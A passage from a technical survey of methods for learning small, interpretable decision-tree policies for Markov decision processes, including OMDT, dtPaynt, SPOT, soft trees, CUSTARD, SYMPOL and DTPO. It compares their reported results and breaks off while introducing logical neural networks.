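The next constraint carries the leaf's action over to the states that reach it. At depth 3, every leaf lies below three inner nodes. For the leaf that a state reaches by going left at all three, the constraint is

(1 − d(s, m₁)) + (1 − d(s, m₂)) + (1 − d(s, m₃)) + c(t, a) − 3 ≤ π(s, a)

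The variable π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. The first four terms are each 0 or 1. If the state reaches the leaf and the leaf prescribes a, the left-hand side is 1 and forces π(s, a) to be 1. Otherwise the left-hand side is 0 or negative, and the constraint has no effect. Where the path turns right, d(s, m) replaces 1 − d(s, m). A further constraint, Σ π(s, a) = 1, allows only one action per state.

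The last constraint links the tree to the occupancies:

x(s, a) ≤ M π(s, a), with M = 1/(1 − γ)

The constraint forces the occupancy of a state-action pair (s, a) to zero if the policy doesn't take action a in state s. Otherwise it has no effect, because no policy makes more than 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits in total. For example, one tree for the chain reboots machine 5 if it is down and machine 10 otherwise. The state with only machine 10 down goes to the second leaf, so the constraints set the occupancy of the other thirteen reboots in that state to zero.

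Vos and Verwer give this program to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Solvers of this type first let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the return of every tree. They then split the problem into cases by fixing variables, which gradually lowers the bound, and keep the best actual tree found so far. When that tree's return equals the bound, the tree is provably the best of its size. If the solver stops early, a better tree could improve the return by at most the remaining gap.

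The bound can fall slowly. Vos and Verwer use γ = 0.99, so M is 100 and a fractional π(s, a) of 0.01 permits one discounted visit. The relaxed program can therefore mix actions almost freely in states that the policy seldom visits.

The program also grows with the number of states, because each state has its own routing and policy variables. For the fourteen-machine chain at depth 3, it would have about 574,000 variables and 2.2 million constraints, although a laptop easily solves the chain when the policy is unrestricted.

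### What imitation loses

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small MDPs, using the optimal policy as VIPER's teacher. Both methods produced trees of depth 3. The table shows normalized returns for eight of the problems, averaged over three runs. Each OMDT run could take up to two hours.

| Problem | States | OMDT | VIPER | Time to prove OMDT's tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 2 seconds |
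| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.68 | 0.19 | not within 2 hours |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| XOR | 200 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 50 seconds |
| Tree-shaped computer network | 128 | 0.70 | 0.57 | not within 2 hours |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | 0.52 | −0.10 | not within 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.43 | 0.80 | not within 2 hours |

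OMDT scored at least 0.92 on 8 of the 13 problems, close to the unrestricted optimum, and proved its tree optimal on 7. It matched or beat VIPER on 11. In the navigation problem, its tree with seven tests performed as well as a tree with 68 that copied the optimal policy exactly. Performance can drop sharply when the tree is too small, and the best depth-2 tree for the same problem scored only 0.06.

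Frozen Lake shows most clearly why copying can fail. An agent crosses a grid of ice, avoiding holes on the way to a goal. Each move takes it in the intended direction or to either side, with a probability of one third each. On the 12 × 12 grid, the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the map, so VIPER's training data covers that area and VIPER uses some of the tree's eight leaves for it. But the small tree can't reproduce the whole route and rarely reaches that area, so those leaves are wasted and too few remain to keep the agent out of the holes on the left. OMDT counts only the reward that the tree itself collects, so it gains nothing by using leaves for states that the tree never reaches.

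Increasing the depth from 2 to 4 did not solve the problem for VIPER. Its score on this grid fell from 0.30 at depth 2 to 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and then 0.81. DAgger's guarantee of good imitation holds only if the student can represent the teacher's policy, which a tree this small can't do.

VIPER scores low on XOR for a different reason, which is that it grows its trees greedily. The right action in XOR depends on whether two coordinates fall in the same half of their range, so neither coordinate helps predict it on its own. The action does not affect the next state, and a tree of depth 2 can represent the optimal policy exactly, so imitating that policy should lose nothing. Since Vos and Verwer ran VIPER with its default settings, greedy growth may also explain some of the gap on Frozen Lake.

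OMDT's solver can run out of time before it finds a good tree. On tic-tac-toe, its depth-3 tree scored 0.43, while its depth-2 tree scored 0.61. A depth-3 tree can represent every depth-2 policy, so the lower score was due to the unfinished search. Vos and Verwer conclude that small problems involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. That holds for the eight problems where a depth-3 tree came close to the optimum. For the other five, the solver did not prove any tree optimal, so the lost reward may come from the size limit, an unfinished search, or both.

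### Ruling out many trees at once

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid the single large program. Their tool, dtPaynt, examines whole sets of trees and tries to discard each set without looking at its members one by one. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a collection of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For a given set of trees, the tool works as follows:

1. Build a reduced MDP that keeps an action in a state only if at least one tree in the set takes that action there.
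2. Solve this MDP with an ordinary solver. The resulting policy is at least as good as every tree in the set, because it may combine actions from different trees.
3. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, ask the SMT solver whether the policy fits in one of the trees. If it does, that tree is the best in the set and becomes the new record.
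5. If it doesn't fit, split the set in two and repeat the process for each part.

In the maze, the search for a depth-2 tree starts with the set of all such trees, and the ordinary solver returns the 12.8-step policy. This policy needs a tree of depth 4, so the tool has to split the set. A simple split would separate the trees that first send the robot up from those that first send it right.

Even a small tree has an enormous number of versions, so it matters how dtPaynt splits the set. When a policy doesn't fit, the SMT solver identifies a few states whose actions no tree in the set can produce together. dtPaynt then looks for two trees that differ in only one place, such as one threshold, and that between them give the policy's action in all of those states. It splits the set at that place. In the experiments, dtPaynt almost always found such a pair.

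Like OMDT, dtPaynt provably finds the best tree of the given shape if it finishes, but both tools usually hit the time limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared them on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, with 20 minutes for each run. On the ten smaller models, they performed about equally well, though OMDT found slightly better trees on two. On the eleven larger models, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT was not ahead at any depth. On three of these, dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT barely improved on a tree with no tests.

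dtPaynt's trees usually earn slightly less reward than an exact copy but are much smaller. For a consensus protocol, it found a tree with 10 tests that was about 38 times smaller than dtControl's and had a normalized return of 0.93. For a larger maze, a tree 25 times smaller scored only 0.76. Because dtPaynt limits depth rather than the number of tests, its trees can also be larger than dtControl's, as on tic-tac-toe, where it needed more tests to reach the optimum. dtControl took less than two seconds for every model.

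dtPaynt can handle models with a million states, but only if a small tree is good enough. For one such model, it found an optimal tree that consists of a single leaf, while dtControl's had 393,000 tests. As with the single-node trees of dtControl2+ε, the system acts at random wherever the leaf's action is unavailable, and in this model that happens to be optimal. On a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states, where random choices are not enough, six tests gave a normalized return of 0.76.

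### Shrinking a tree piece by piece

When a good policy needs a deep tree, dtPaynt cannot search through all the possible trees, but it can still improve one that another tool has built. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with a dtControl tree that exactly reproduces an optimal policy, choose a subtree of depth 7 and keep the rest fixed. dtPaynt then looks for a smaller subtree to replace it. This search is much easier because it only has to choose actions for the states that reach the subtree. The tool repeats the procedure on other subtrees, and the user sets how much value the whole tree may lose.

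For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtControl's tree had 236 tests and a depth of 19. In 30 minutes, dtPaynt examined 34 subtrees and replaced 24 of them. The final tree had 22 tests and a depth of 6, and it lost less than 1% of the optimal value. A consensus protocol was harder, although it had only 23,000 states. After an hour, dtPaynt had reduced its tree from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many to follow as a whole.

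Andriushchenko and colleagues developed this combination into a local search called dtNESt, which alternates between learning trees from optimal policies and minimizing their size within a restricted neighbourhood. They report much smaller trees on MDPs far beyond what methods that search for the best tree outright can handle.

The local search cannot prove that no better tree exists, because a much smaller tree may have a completely different structure. For example, on the model of two stations sharing a bus, dtNESt's tree was five times as large as the one dtControl2+ε found with a tiny tolerance.

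### Improving the tree one step at a time

Another way to avoid the large program is to treat the values of later states as known while choosing the tree. Grand-Clément and colleagues do this for problems with a fixed number of decisions, using a separate tree for each decision. They first consider solving the unrestricted MDP and fitting a tree to the optimal actions at each decision. But those actions are optimal only if the later actions are too, so once a small tree changes the later actions, the earlier tree has been fitted to the wrong target.

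Their algorithm therefore works backwards. It chooses the tree for the last decision, computes the costs that result from using this tree, and uses those costs to choose the tree before it. Each step is a problem with a single decision, so any method for learning classification trees can solve it. The best tree also depends on which states the earlier decisions lead to. The algorithm hasn't chosen the trees for those decisions yet, so it gives all states equal weight, and Grand-Clément and colleagues offer no guarantee for the result.

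Grand-Clément and colleagues used the method to write rules for allocating scarce ventilators to COVID-19 patients. New York State's 2015 guidelines call for assessing patients, mainly by a score for organ failure, when they first need a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. The researchers built an MDP from the records of 807 patients at a New York hospital system and simulated shortages of different severity. In these simulations, their trees led to up to 25% fewer excess deaths than either the state guidelines or a first-come, first-served rule, and excluded fewer patients than the guidelines.

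Testing such rules in a prospective trial would be unethical, so the evidence comes from simulation. The MDP models one patient at a time and represents the shortage as a penalty for using a ventilator, because a model of all patients together would be too large to solve.

Xiong and colleagues use a similar alternation for discounted MDPs in their method, SPOT. It starts from some policy and computes the value V_old(s) of each state under it. It then looks for the tree T that maximizes

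Σ w(s) Q_old(s, T(s)), where Q_old(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)

Here T(s) is the tree's action in state s, and w(s) is a weight, in principle the discounted number of visits to s under the old policy. SPOT then computes the values of the new tree and repeats the process. It returns the best tree from all the rounds.

With V_old held constant, the states affect each other only through the tree they share. SPOT uses this to compute quick upper bounds for a set of possible trees, by finding the best result any of them gives for each state and adding these up. No single tree in the set can do better than this total, because all states have to use the same tree. SPOT can compute the states' results in parallel, and it only has to branch on the tests and leaf actions, not on routing variables for every state. On a model of the FireWire protocol, Gurobi needed 11,528 seconds for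 a single step, while SPOT's own search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

Xiong and colleagues write that every iteration yields the optimal decision tree. Their theorem shows only that the search within an iteration converges to the tree with the highest weighted sum for the current V_old. That tree may not have the highest return, because the sum assumes that the new tree chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones, whereas the new tree actually chooses every action.

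The machine chain shows how much the two can differ. Suppose again that machines 5 and 10 are down, the tree is a single leaf, and the weights are the visits under the old policy. If the old leaf always reboots machine 5, rebooting machine 10 once and then returning to the old policy would give 130 instead of 90, so the step switches to a leaf that always reboots machine 10. The value of that leaf is only 40. The next step switches back to machine 5 for the same reason, and the method alternates between the two leaves forever, even though each step is optimal by its own measure. SPOT would still return the right leaf here because it keeps the best tree it has seen, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree in general.

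SPOT converges to the optimal solution if every state has a positive weight and some tree within the size limit represents an optimal policy of the unrestricted MDP. The second condition fails whenever the size limit lowers the achievable reward, so the guarantee does not cover those cases.

The experiments were also less strict than the theory. Each step ran for at most five minutes and kept the best tree found by then. On average, only a random half of the tree's parameters could change in a given step. All weights were 1, so states the tree never reaches counted as much as those it visits constantly, which could cause the same waste that hurt VIPER on Frozen Lake. On tic-tac-toe and the tiger problem, the search could not prove a single step optimal within four hours.

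With an hour per problem and trees of depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine MDPs and lost on four. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes helped greatly on the FireWire model, where it reached a normalized return of 0.64, compared with 0.05 for OMDT alone. This version did worse than both OMDT and plain SPOT on three problems, although Xiong and colleagues say it consistently outperforms them. One of the three was the tiger problem, where it scored 0.65, compared with 0.81 for OMDT and 0.84 for plain SPOT. One of the largest reported gains, 506%, is an increase from 0.0005 to 0.0029, so both trees were hardly better than random. Xiong and colleagues did not compare SPOT with dtPaynt.

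They also interpret the tree for the tiger problem, which covers 625 states with eight leaves. They say the tiger moves up when it is below its prey, but the tree tests whether the tiger's own vertical position is at most 0.4, which can be true when the antelope is lower still. Because the tree compares one variable at a time with a constant, it cannot directly test whether the tiger is below the antelope. People can therefore give a neater explanation than the tests support, even for a tree that anyone can follow by hand.

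### Searching with only a simulator

OMDT, dtPaynt and SPOT all need a finite set of states and their transition probabilities. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) instead uses a simulator that returns the next state. The simulator must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The user also supplies one or more starting states and a list of thresholds for the tests. The program goes through the possible trees from smallest to largest, runs each one in the simulator, and returns the smallest of those that reach the goal in the fewest steps.

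The search is feasible because the program skips trees that would behave exactly like an earlier one. Suppose a tree tests whether a variable is at least 1, and the lowest value that passes during the run is 2.3. A threshold of 2 would have led to the same decisions, so the program goes straight to 3. If no value passes, it can skip every higher threshold for that variable. The program also stops a run as soon as the tree being tested can no longer beat the best one so far.

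Demirović and colleagues tried the method on three standard control problems with two actions each. For balancing a pole on a cart with a tree of depth 2, skipping reduced the number of trees tested from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. For swinging up a pendulum, it reduced the time from 13.8 seconds to 3.2. With several starting states, the method optimizes the worst result among them. Using 100 starting states instead of one made the pole problem take only about six times as long, because the program drops a tree at the first starting state that rules it out.

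The running time grows exponentially with the number of tests and depends heavily on the thresholds. At depth 3, with 20 thresholds per variable, the average time was between five and eight minutes. Using more thresholds doesn't always slow the search down. On the pole problem, the search took 1,420 seconds on average with 10 thresholds per variable but only 10 seconds with 15, because the 15 thresholds allowed a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps, and the search could stop once it found that tree.

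The proof of optimality covers only the listed thresholds and the starting states the user supplied. A better tree may exist with a threshold between two listed values, and the chosen tree may fail from a starting state that was not supplied. Randomness is a more serious obstacle. The method could handle the simplified machine chain, where reboots always succeed and nothing else changes. In the full SysAdmin problem, machines fail at random, so a single run doesn't show how good a tree is, and two trees that make the same decisions can produce different runs. Demirović and colleagues leave such problems to future work.

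## Training a decision tree by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator and works with random outcomes, so it could train a tree for the full SysAdmin problem, where machines fail at random. However, most current algorithms were designed for neural networks. They improve a policy by making many small changes to its parameters, which doesn't work well for a decision tree.

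### Why a hard test gives no gradient

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy and estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. They then adjust the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. This requires the derivative of each action's probability with respect to each parameter. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update. It trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic isn't used after training, so it doesn't make the final policy harder to read.

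For a test such as x ≤ 2, the derivative of the action probabilities with respect to the threshold is almost always zero. A state with x = 1.5 passes whether the threshold is 2 or 2.01, so its action probabilities stay the same. They jump only when the threshold crosses 1.5. In the machine chain, where every variable is 0 or 1, all thresholds between 0 and 1 give the same policy. Switching from a test on machine 5 to one on machine 6 is also a jump. Gradient methods can therefore adjust the action probabilities in the leaves, but they can't choose the tests.

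### Soft trees and what hardening loses

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each hard test with a smooth one, an idea from a 1999 model for supervised learning. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the variables and turns it into a probability:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β · x − φ)))

Here β contains one weight per variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how steeply the probability rises. A state goes down the "true" branch with probability μ(x) and the "false" branch with probability 1 − μ(x). The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so a leaf reached through two branches with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 has probability 0.28. The policy averages the action probabilities of all the leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching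 it. This makes the policy differentiable with respect to every parameter, so PPO can train the whole tree.

Such a soft tree is hard to read because every node mixes all the variables and every leaf influences every decision. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training. Each node keeps only the variable with the largest weight, and the new threshold is φ divided by that weight. Each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

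Hardening can reverse a confident decision. Suppose a two-leaf tree balances a pole on a cart, where x₁ is the pole's lean to the right and x₂ is its falling speed in that direction, both in scaled units. The weights are 0.6 and 0.5, φ is 0.3 and α is 10. The "true" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "false" leaf with probability 0.2. If x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.64 and μ is about 0.97, so the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 0.88. The hardened tree ignores the speed, which was the main reason to push right, and compares only x₁ with a threshold of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Since 0.4 is below 0.5, the state goes to the "false" leaf, where the hardened tree always pushes left.

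Converting the trained tree into a standard one changes its policy little if one weight dominates in every node and the sigmoids are steep. The table shows average rewards from Silva and colleagues' experiments. The imitation tree is a standard tree fitted once to the best model's recorded decisions, without VIPER's repeated rounds.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network | Imitation tree |
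|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

The hardened trees are competitive with the best network on the pole and wildfire tasks, as Silva and colleagues claim, but on Lunar Lander hardening lowered the score by more than 180 points. The pole results may also be optimistic, because they come from the best agents in a sweep over tree sizes. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardening reduced the average score on the pole task over five training runs from 500 to 128. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024)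 also states that hardening usually causes a significant drop in performance.

Silva and colleagues recommend training soft trees with policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, rather than Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. They base this on a single small example, a line of four states where the best threshold is 2.5. The Q-learning update was zero at five different thresholds, only one of which was the best, so training could stall at a bad one. The policy gradient update was zero only at about 2.47.

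### Making each test an action

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids hardening by modifying the MDP instead of the tree. Its method, CUSTARD, trains an ordinary neural network on the modified MDP, where the network's policy is equivalent to a hard tree.

The modified state contains the original state plus a lower and an upper bound on each variable. At first the bounds cover the variable's whole range. The agent can take the original actions and also information-gathering actions, each of which compares one variable with a threshold and tightens one of that variable's bounds. An information-gathering action leaves the original state unchanged and gives a small negative reward ζ. An original action has its usual effect and resets all the bounds.

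In the machine chain, let a value of 1 mean that a machine is down. Each machine's lower bound starts at 0 and its upper bound at 1. The agent might compare machine 1's value with 0.5. If machine 1 is down, its lower bound rises to 0.5, and the agent reboots it. Otherwise its upper bound falls to 0.5, and the agent tests machine 2. After each reboot, the agent starts again without any information about the machines.

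The policy may use only the bounds, because an agent that could also use the original state could pick the best action without any tests. With this restriction, we can convert the network exactly into a tree. We start with the widest bounds and look up the network's action. An original action becomes a leaf, while an information-gathering action becomes a test, and we repeat the procedure for each of the two sets of bounds that the test can produce.

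Standard Q-learning doesn't work with this restriction. It updates the value of an action using the value of the next observation, but the next observation is the same set of widest bounds after every original action. The estimate would be the same whether the reboot had fixed the chain or done nothing. CUSTARD therefore trains a second value function that uses the full state, which supplies the targets for learning but doesn't choose actions.

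In a crafting task with seven items, the method found trees of depth 4 that earned as much reward as VIPER's trees of depth 6. On a simulated road with potholes, where the maximum score is 50, its best version scored 49.2 and VIPER scored 46.3. The PPO version scored only 45.4, with trees of average depth about 1. A policy that always stays in the safe lane needs no tests and earns about 45.

### Limits of this approach

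Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, investigated why this kind of training often fails. Its objective is to maximize

E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the usual reward for an original action and ζ for a test. The value of ζ thus sets the trade-off between reward and the size of the tree.

They point out that an agent that sees only the bounds faces a partially observable MDP, a model in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. The best policy for such a problem usually relies on past observations. A tree's policy must be deterministic and memoryless, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, even with known transition probabilities. The best memoryless policy may also have to choose actions at random, which an ordinary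 tree can't do.

Learning is difficult because the value of an observation depends on the policy. Every decision starts from the widest bounds, so the value of an action there is an average over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by how often it is in each. Those frequencies depend on the policy, so when the policy changes, the average changes and earlier estimates become outdated.

Kohler and colleagues tested this on a grid of four cells. The agent starts in a random cell and earns 1 for every action it takes in the bottom-right cell. A tree with one test can represent an optimal policy, which is to go right from the left-hand column and down from the right-hand column. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, their formulas give the following values for the modified problem.

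| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always go down, or always go right | 49.8 |
| Test forever | 50.0 |
| Tree with one test | 73.9 |
| Go right or down at random, without testing | 98.5 |

They ran each of six algorithms 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, a range in which the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy. The algorithms were Q-learning, a variant called Sarsa, a policy-gradient method, and a version of each that uses the full state during training, as CUSTARD does. None found the one-test tree reliably, and the most common result was a single leaf. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned a single leaf almost every time. Using the full state during training helped Q-learning and Sarsa, but they were still unreliable.

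To measure the effect of partial observability, Kohler and colleagues then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried many training settings. Across these settings, Q-learning found the optimal policy in 3% of runs when the agent saw only the bounds, and in 50% when it saw the full state. With the best settings, the versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that use the full state during training found the one-test tree in all ten of their runs. The problem is solvable, but users would have to find the right settings without knowing the optimal tree in advance.

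The positive ζ is unusual because it rewards the agent for testing, but it is necessary here because each test takes up a time step. In the goal cell, the one-test tree alternates between a test worth 0.5 and a move worth 1, while an agent that always goes down earns 1 at every step. Once the agent reaches the goal cell, it spends most of its time there, and testing there only lowers its reward. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* uses a separate discount factor close to 1 for tests, so a test hardly reduces the value of later rewards. With a factor of exactly 1 and a penalty of 0.01 per test, the one-test tree would be worth about 98, while a single leaf would still be worth about 50. This would increase the better tree's advantage, but the agent would still see only the bounds.

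Training worked when the agent's actions had no effect on the next state. Kohler and colleagues turned a classification task into an MDP where each action labels an example and the next example is drawn at random. The widest bounds then always cover the same distribution of examples, whatever the policy does, so the problem is an ordinary MDP over the bounds. Reinforcement learning consistently found the optimal tree. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies Iterative Bounding MDPs to classification in the same way. In the machine chain, each reboot determines the next state, so this exception doesn't apply.

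In supplementary material that may not have gone through peer review, Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original results on the pole task with trees of depth 2. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* reports average scores of 199 to 200 out of 200. Their averages were at most 139 with PPO and 53 with a deep Q-network. Individual runs produced trees that scored 160 or more, but the most common trees repeated one action forever. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* limits the depth by forbidding further tests after a set number in a row. Kohler and colleagues wanted every action to be available in every state, so they instead ended the episode or gave a penalty when the agent exceeded the limit, or set no limit at all. They also left out the original's nearest-neighbour version, which had the best overall results.

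Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation or trees with trainable parameters instead. However, imitation can fail on their grid. All four actions are equally good in the goal cell, and if the teacher goes left there, its policy uses three actions. A tree with one test can't copy that policy because it has only two leaves. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

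### Training the tree itself

SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, trains a tree with PPO and keeps its splits hard throughout, so each node tests one variable and outputs 0 or 1. Each node stores a weight and a threshold for every variable. To choose an action, the tree uses only the variable with the largest weight at each node and rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1. Training ignores this selection and rounding when it computes gradients, a technique called a straight-through operator. For example, if a variable is 0.4 and its threshold is 0.5, the sigmoid of the difference, -0.1, is 0.475, which the tree rounds to 0. The update uses the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25, although the true slope is zero. The gradient is therefore approximate, but people read the same tree that was used to collect rewards in training.

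A change near the root can redirect many states at once, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore starts with small samples of experience to learn quickly, then makes them up to 128 times larger for stability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) claims that the approach extends to any gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

Marton and colleagues started with trees of depth 7, which have 255 nodes, and removed redundant branches after training. The final trees averaged about 50 nodes. They compared SYMPOL with trees trained to imitate a neural network using a simplified version of VIPER. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

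| Task | SYMPOL | Imitation, depth 5 | Imitation, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Grid with a gap in a lava wall, larger version | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL outperforms imitation by a wide margin on the pendulum, even though the depth-8 imitation trees averaged 292 nodes across the tasks. None of the trees comes close to solving Lunar Lander. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning that the trained policy and the final tree perform equally well. This follows from keeping the tree hard, and it doesn't show that the tree is the best of its size.

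In one grid task, the tree showed a flaw that wasn't apparent from the agent's score. The agent reached its goal reliably, but it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Retraining with random positions fixed the problem.

DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), by Vos and Verwer, never differentiates the tests at all. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats the following steps:

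1. Run the tree for 10,000 time steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. For each visited state, compute the action probabilities that would result from a small gradient step.
3. Fit a new tree to these probabilities with a standard greedy learner.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

The gradient in step 2 applies to the probabilities, which can change smoothly. For example, if the tree pushes left with probability 0.5 and the advantage of doing so is 1, a gradient step for that state alone raises the target to about 0.73. The learner in step 3 then searches for tests that separate states with different targets. Every ten rounds, DTPO evaluates a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most likely action, and it returns the best copy at the end.

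DTPO rebuilds the tree's structure in every round and limits only the number of leaves, although Kohler and colleagues list it among the methods that fix the structure in advance. Because the tree is rebuilt, each sample has to contain enough experience to recover what the previous tree had learned.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves and three runs per task. DTPO had the higher average on seven tasks and VIPER on ten, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network, and VIPER's results depended heavily on how well the teacher performed. On the three-dimensional navigation task, the teacher and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3 and a PPO network 53.2. On the 12 × 12 Frozen Lake, the teacher scored 0.64 and VIPER 0.62, while DTPO scored 0.15 and the PPO network 0.01.

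The navigation task was also easier than the version OMDT solved. No reinforcement learning algorithm had found a good policy for the original, so Vos and Verwer cut the risk of disappearing in each cell to a fifth. OMDT takes the transition probabilities as input, so it doesn't have to find the goal by trial and error.

### Whether the results conflict

All these methods have been tried on the pole task, but some runs stop at 200 steps and others at 500, so the table gives average scores as a share of the maximum.

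| Method | Tree size | Score | Imitation in the same experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, hardened (Silva and colleagues) | up to 32 leaves | 100% | 13% |
| Soft tree, hardened (Marton and colleagues) | 17 nodes on average over all tasks | 26% | 89–95% |
| SYMPOL | 50 nodes on average over all tasks | 100% | 89–95% |
| DTPO | up to 16 leaves | 99% | 73% |
| CUSTARD, original results | depth 2 | 99–100% | 100% |
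| CUSTARD, reproduction with PPO | depth 2 | 70% | typically 93% |

Bastani and colleagues showed that a three-node tree can balance the pole perfectly, so the low scores come from the training method, not the size limit. The two rows for CUSTARD conflict. The reproduction limited depth differently, which may explain part of the difference.

Kohler and colleagues' negative results are compatible with the success of SYMPOL and DTPO because the agent's task is different. With CUSTARD, the agent has to learn each test as a separate action while the state is hidden. SYMPOL and DTPO apply the whole tree to the full state in a single time step, so the agent never has to decide whether to gather more information. Kohler and colleagues' title is therefore broader than their experiments, which cover only the approach of *Iterative Bounding MDPs*.

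SYMPOL and DTPO can still settle on a tree that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. Neither provides an upper bound like OMDT's, so when a 16-leaf tree scores badly, the user can't tell whether 16 leaves are too few or training has failed.

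## How a logical neural network represents and learns rules

Logical neural networks (LNNs) are meant to be trainable by gradient descent, unlike trees with hard tests, and easier to read than trees with soft tests. Gradient descent can change an LNN's weights smoothly, while constraints keep each neuron close to the logical operation it represents ("and", "or" or "not"), so a person can still read the network as a set of formulas. Riegel, Gray and colleagues introduced the framework at IBM Research in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020).

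An LNN represents logical formulas. It becomes a policy when some of those formulas end in an action, as in "if machine 1 is up and machine 2 is down, reboot machine 2".

### An AND with weights

The first artificial neurons were logic gates. *Neural=Symbolic* (Riegel, 2021) starts from the 1943 model of McCulloch and Pitts, in which a neuron with inputs of 0 or 1 computes "p and q" by checking whether p + q exceeds 1.5. Later neurons had weights and smooth outputs, which made them trainable, but an output such as 0.6 no longer meant true or false.

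In an LNN, every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, and a threshold α, greater than one half, says how to read it. A value of at least α counts as true and a value of at most 1 − α as false. With α = 0.8, a value of 0.9 is true, 0.1 is false and 0.5 is neither. The weighted AND of several inputs is

AND = clamp(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

where clamp replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The term 1 − xᵢ is the shortfall of input i, the distance between its value and complete truth. The neuron multiplies each shortfall by a weight and subtracts the total from β. If β and all weights are 1, two inputs give x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This is the AND of Łukasiewicz logic, a many-valued logic from 1920. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is "not (not x and not y)", and "if x then y" is "not x, or y".

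The neuron resembles the node of a soft tree, but an LNN restricts the weights, because most choices wouldn't give an AND. With two weights of 1 and β = 3, for example, two completely false inputs would produce 1. Riegel and colleagues impose two constraints, in addition to requiring that no weight is negative:

β − wᵢα ≤ 1 − α, for every input i

β − Σ wᵢ(1 − α) ≥ α

The first constraint requires the output to be false when one input is only just false and all others are completely true. The second requires the output to be true when every input is only just true. Raising an input never lowers the output, so satisfying these borderline cases ensures that the output is also correct in all the clearer ones.

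Suppose α = 0.8, both weights are 1.5 and β is 1.4.

| First input | Second input | Before clamping | Output | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | true |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 | 0.8 | true |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 − 0.15 − 0.6 | 0.65 | neither |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 − 0 − 1.2 | 0.2 | false |

Both constraints hold with equality. If β and the weights were all 1, two inputs of 0.8 would give an output of only 0.6, so an AND of two true statements would not be true.

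### Why long rules need a high threshold

The two constraints are not always compatible. With n inputs of equal weight w, they require

α + nw(1 − α) ≤ β ≤ 1 − α + wα

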